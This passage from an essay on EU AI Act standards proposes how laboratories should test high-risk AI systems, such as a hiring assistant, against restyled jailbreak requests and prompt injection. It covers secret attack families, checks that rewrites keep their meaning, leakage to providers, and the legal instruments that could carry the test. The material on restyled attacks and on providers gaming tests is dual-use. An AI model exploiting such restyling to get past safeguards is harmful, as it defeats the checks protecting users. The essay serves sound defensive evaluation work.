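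Two laboratories will write different requests, so they can reach different verdicts. Even if their tests are equally hard, a system with a true failure rate of 3% in its worst family would pass at one laboratory and fail at the other about half the time. At 1% or 8%, the verdicts would almost always agree. The Commission's reviewers want tests that anyone can reproduce. This method meets that demand for clearly good and clearly bad systems, but not for borderline ones. More requests would narrow the borderline range. Laboratories could also check that their tests are equally hard by trying them on the same reference systems with known weaknesses.

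A provider can usually log every request sent to its system, so leakage is unavoidable. The examiner should therefore use each set of requests for only one assessment and then release it. The released requests could be added to the public benchmark to keep it more current. A provider might still learn about new attack families from a former laboratory employee. An unusually low failure rate on those families, compared with other new ones, would be a warning sign.

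Providers usually question whether a rewrite keeps its meaning because they fear unfair failures. But rewrites that have become harmless also make a system look safer. In Emmerson and colleagues' check, 17% of rewrites did not keep the same harm. If that share of a set of 400 had become harmless, only 332 real attacks would remain, and 12 unsafe answers would give an upper bound of 5.8%, above the 5% limit.

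The examiner should check the rewrites before sending them to the product. People who don't know the product compare each rewrite with its original, a model without safeguards answers the rewrite, and the examiner replaces any whose meaning has changed. Removing rewrites after seeing the product's answers would let either side influence the result.

### Who holds the test under internal control

If Alder's provider wrote its own secret test, the test would not be secret from Alder's developers, the people it most needs to be hidden from. Having a separate team inside the company write it would be better than nothing, but that team would still work for the same employer as the developers.

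Part of the problem has a technical solution. The provider first files the fingerprints of its system in a public register. The register then publishes a random number, and software specified in the standard uses that number to choose the base requests, the styles and the details of each rewrite. Nobody knows the test before the system is fixed, but anyone with the number and the software can recreate it afterwards, so the provider can run the test itself and an authority can check the result later.

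This works only for known families. The software is public, so a provider can practise on thousands of other draws. Practice on styles that real applicants use is welcome because it improves the product. Somebody outside the company still needs to keep new families secret.

An accredited laboratory could write the new attack families for a fee, but it would then depend on its client. A public body such as the Joint Research Centre could instead write them and assign them to laboratories at random. The Digital Omnibus contains a partial model. For high-risk systems that need third-party assessment and that the Commission's AI Office supervises, the Commission must entrust the tests to notified bodies, which act on its behalf while the provider pays.

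That arrangement doesn't apply to a hiring assistant under internal control, and a standard can't add a notified body to a procedure for which the Act requires none. A standard could probably specify a test whose items come from outside the company, since this is a testing method and the provider still makes the assessment. No court has decided how much outside involvement a standard can require.

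### Where the clause could go

Four legal instruments could carry the clause or part of it:

| Instrument | Who writes the test | Presumption of conformity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | European standards committees | Yes, once the Commission cites it | Slow, and needs consensus |
| Restricted citation | Nobody | Withheld from the weak part | Cannot add a better test |
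| Common specifications | The Commission | Yes | Available only under certain conditions |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts | No | Covers models, not high-risk systems |

A harmonised standard is the best place for the testing requirement because it could apply to every high-risk system and give providers a reason to use the test. The list of known attack families should be in a separate document that experts revise every year, as they do for smart cards. The rest of the requirement should be in the standard's binding text because, as the Joint Research Centre points out, documents that contain only guidance can't support a presumption of conformity.

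The current drafts would need changes. In August 2026 Germany's standards body, DIN, registered a separate robustness part, listed as *AI trustworthiness framework*. Both this part and the cybersecurity draft could still miss restyled requests, such as a request turned into a play. The cybersecurity draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which describes a slightly altered photograph much better than a restyled request. Its definition of direct prompt injection fits better, because it covers crafted instructions that make a system act against its intended use.

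The draft's chapter on testing is only about three pages long, so it is unlikely to contain detailed limits for each attack family. It also lets a provider use alternative measures when a specific technique is not reasonably attainable, if the provider documents why. That is sensible for immature techniques, but under internal control the provider would be assessing its own justification.

The full clause would probably have to wait for a second edition, because little time is left to add it. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group that would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the standards due by the end of 2026.

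If the first edition of the standard accepts a benchmark score as proof of robustness, a restricted citation is the realistic first step. Providers would then have to justify their own tests, and the committee would have a strong reason to improve the standard.

Common specifications could supply the missing test. They also put more pressure on providers than a standard does, because providers who depart from them must justify a solution that is at least equivalent. But the European Commission's *Article 41* sets two conditions. The first is that the standards process has failed in one of four ways, and it has already failed in one by missing its deadline. The second is that no standard for the requirement has been cited and none is expected within a reasonable period, which is harder to show when publication is planned for January. If the Commission restricted the citation of a robustness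 test, it could plausibly argue that no cited standard covers that part of Article 15, but this argument is untested.

The Commission would also have to repeal common specifications once it cites a standard on the same requirements, so a weaker test could replace a strict one. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that the Commission has so far planned only non-binding guidelines. The guidelines could still include the clause as an example, which would let laboratories try it before anyone has to pass it.

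The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) would apply directly to few companies. Its drafters assumed that its systemic-risk obligations would cover about 5 to 15 providers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The company behind Birch would almost certainly not be one of them, but its model supplier might be. Under the Code, external evaluators should get access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. A laboratory would also need this access to check whether its rewrites are still harmful. If suppliers tested their models against new attack families under the Code, companies like Birch's would start with a more robust model, but they would still have to test the finished assistant.
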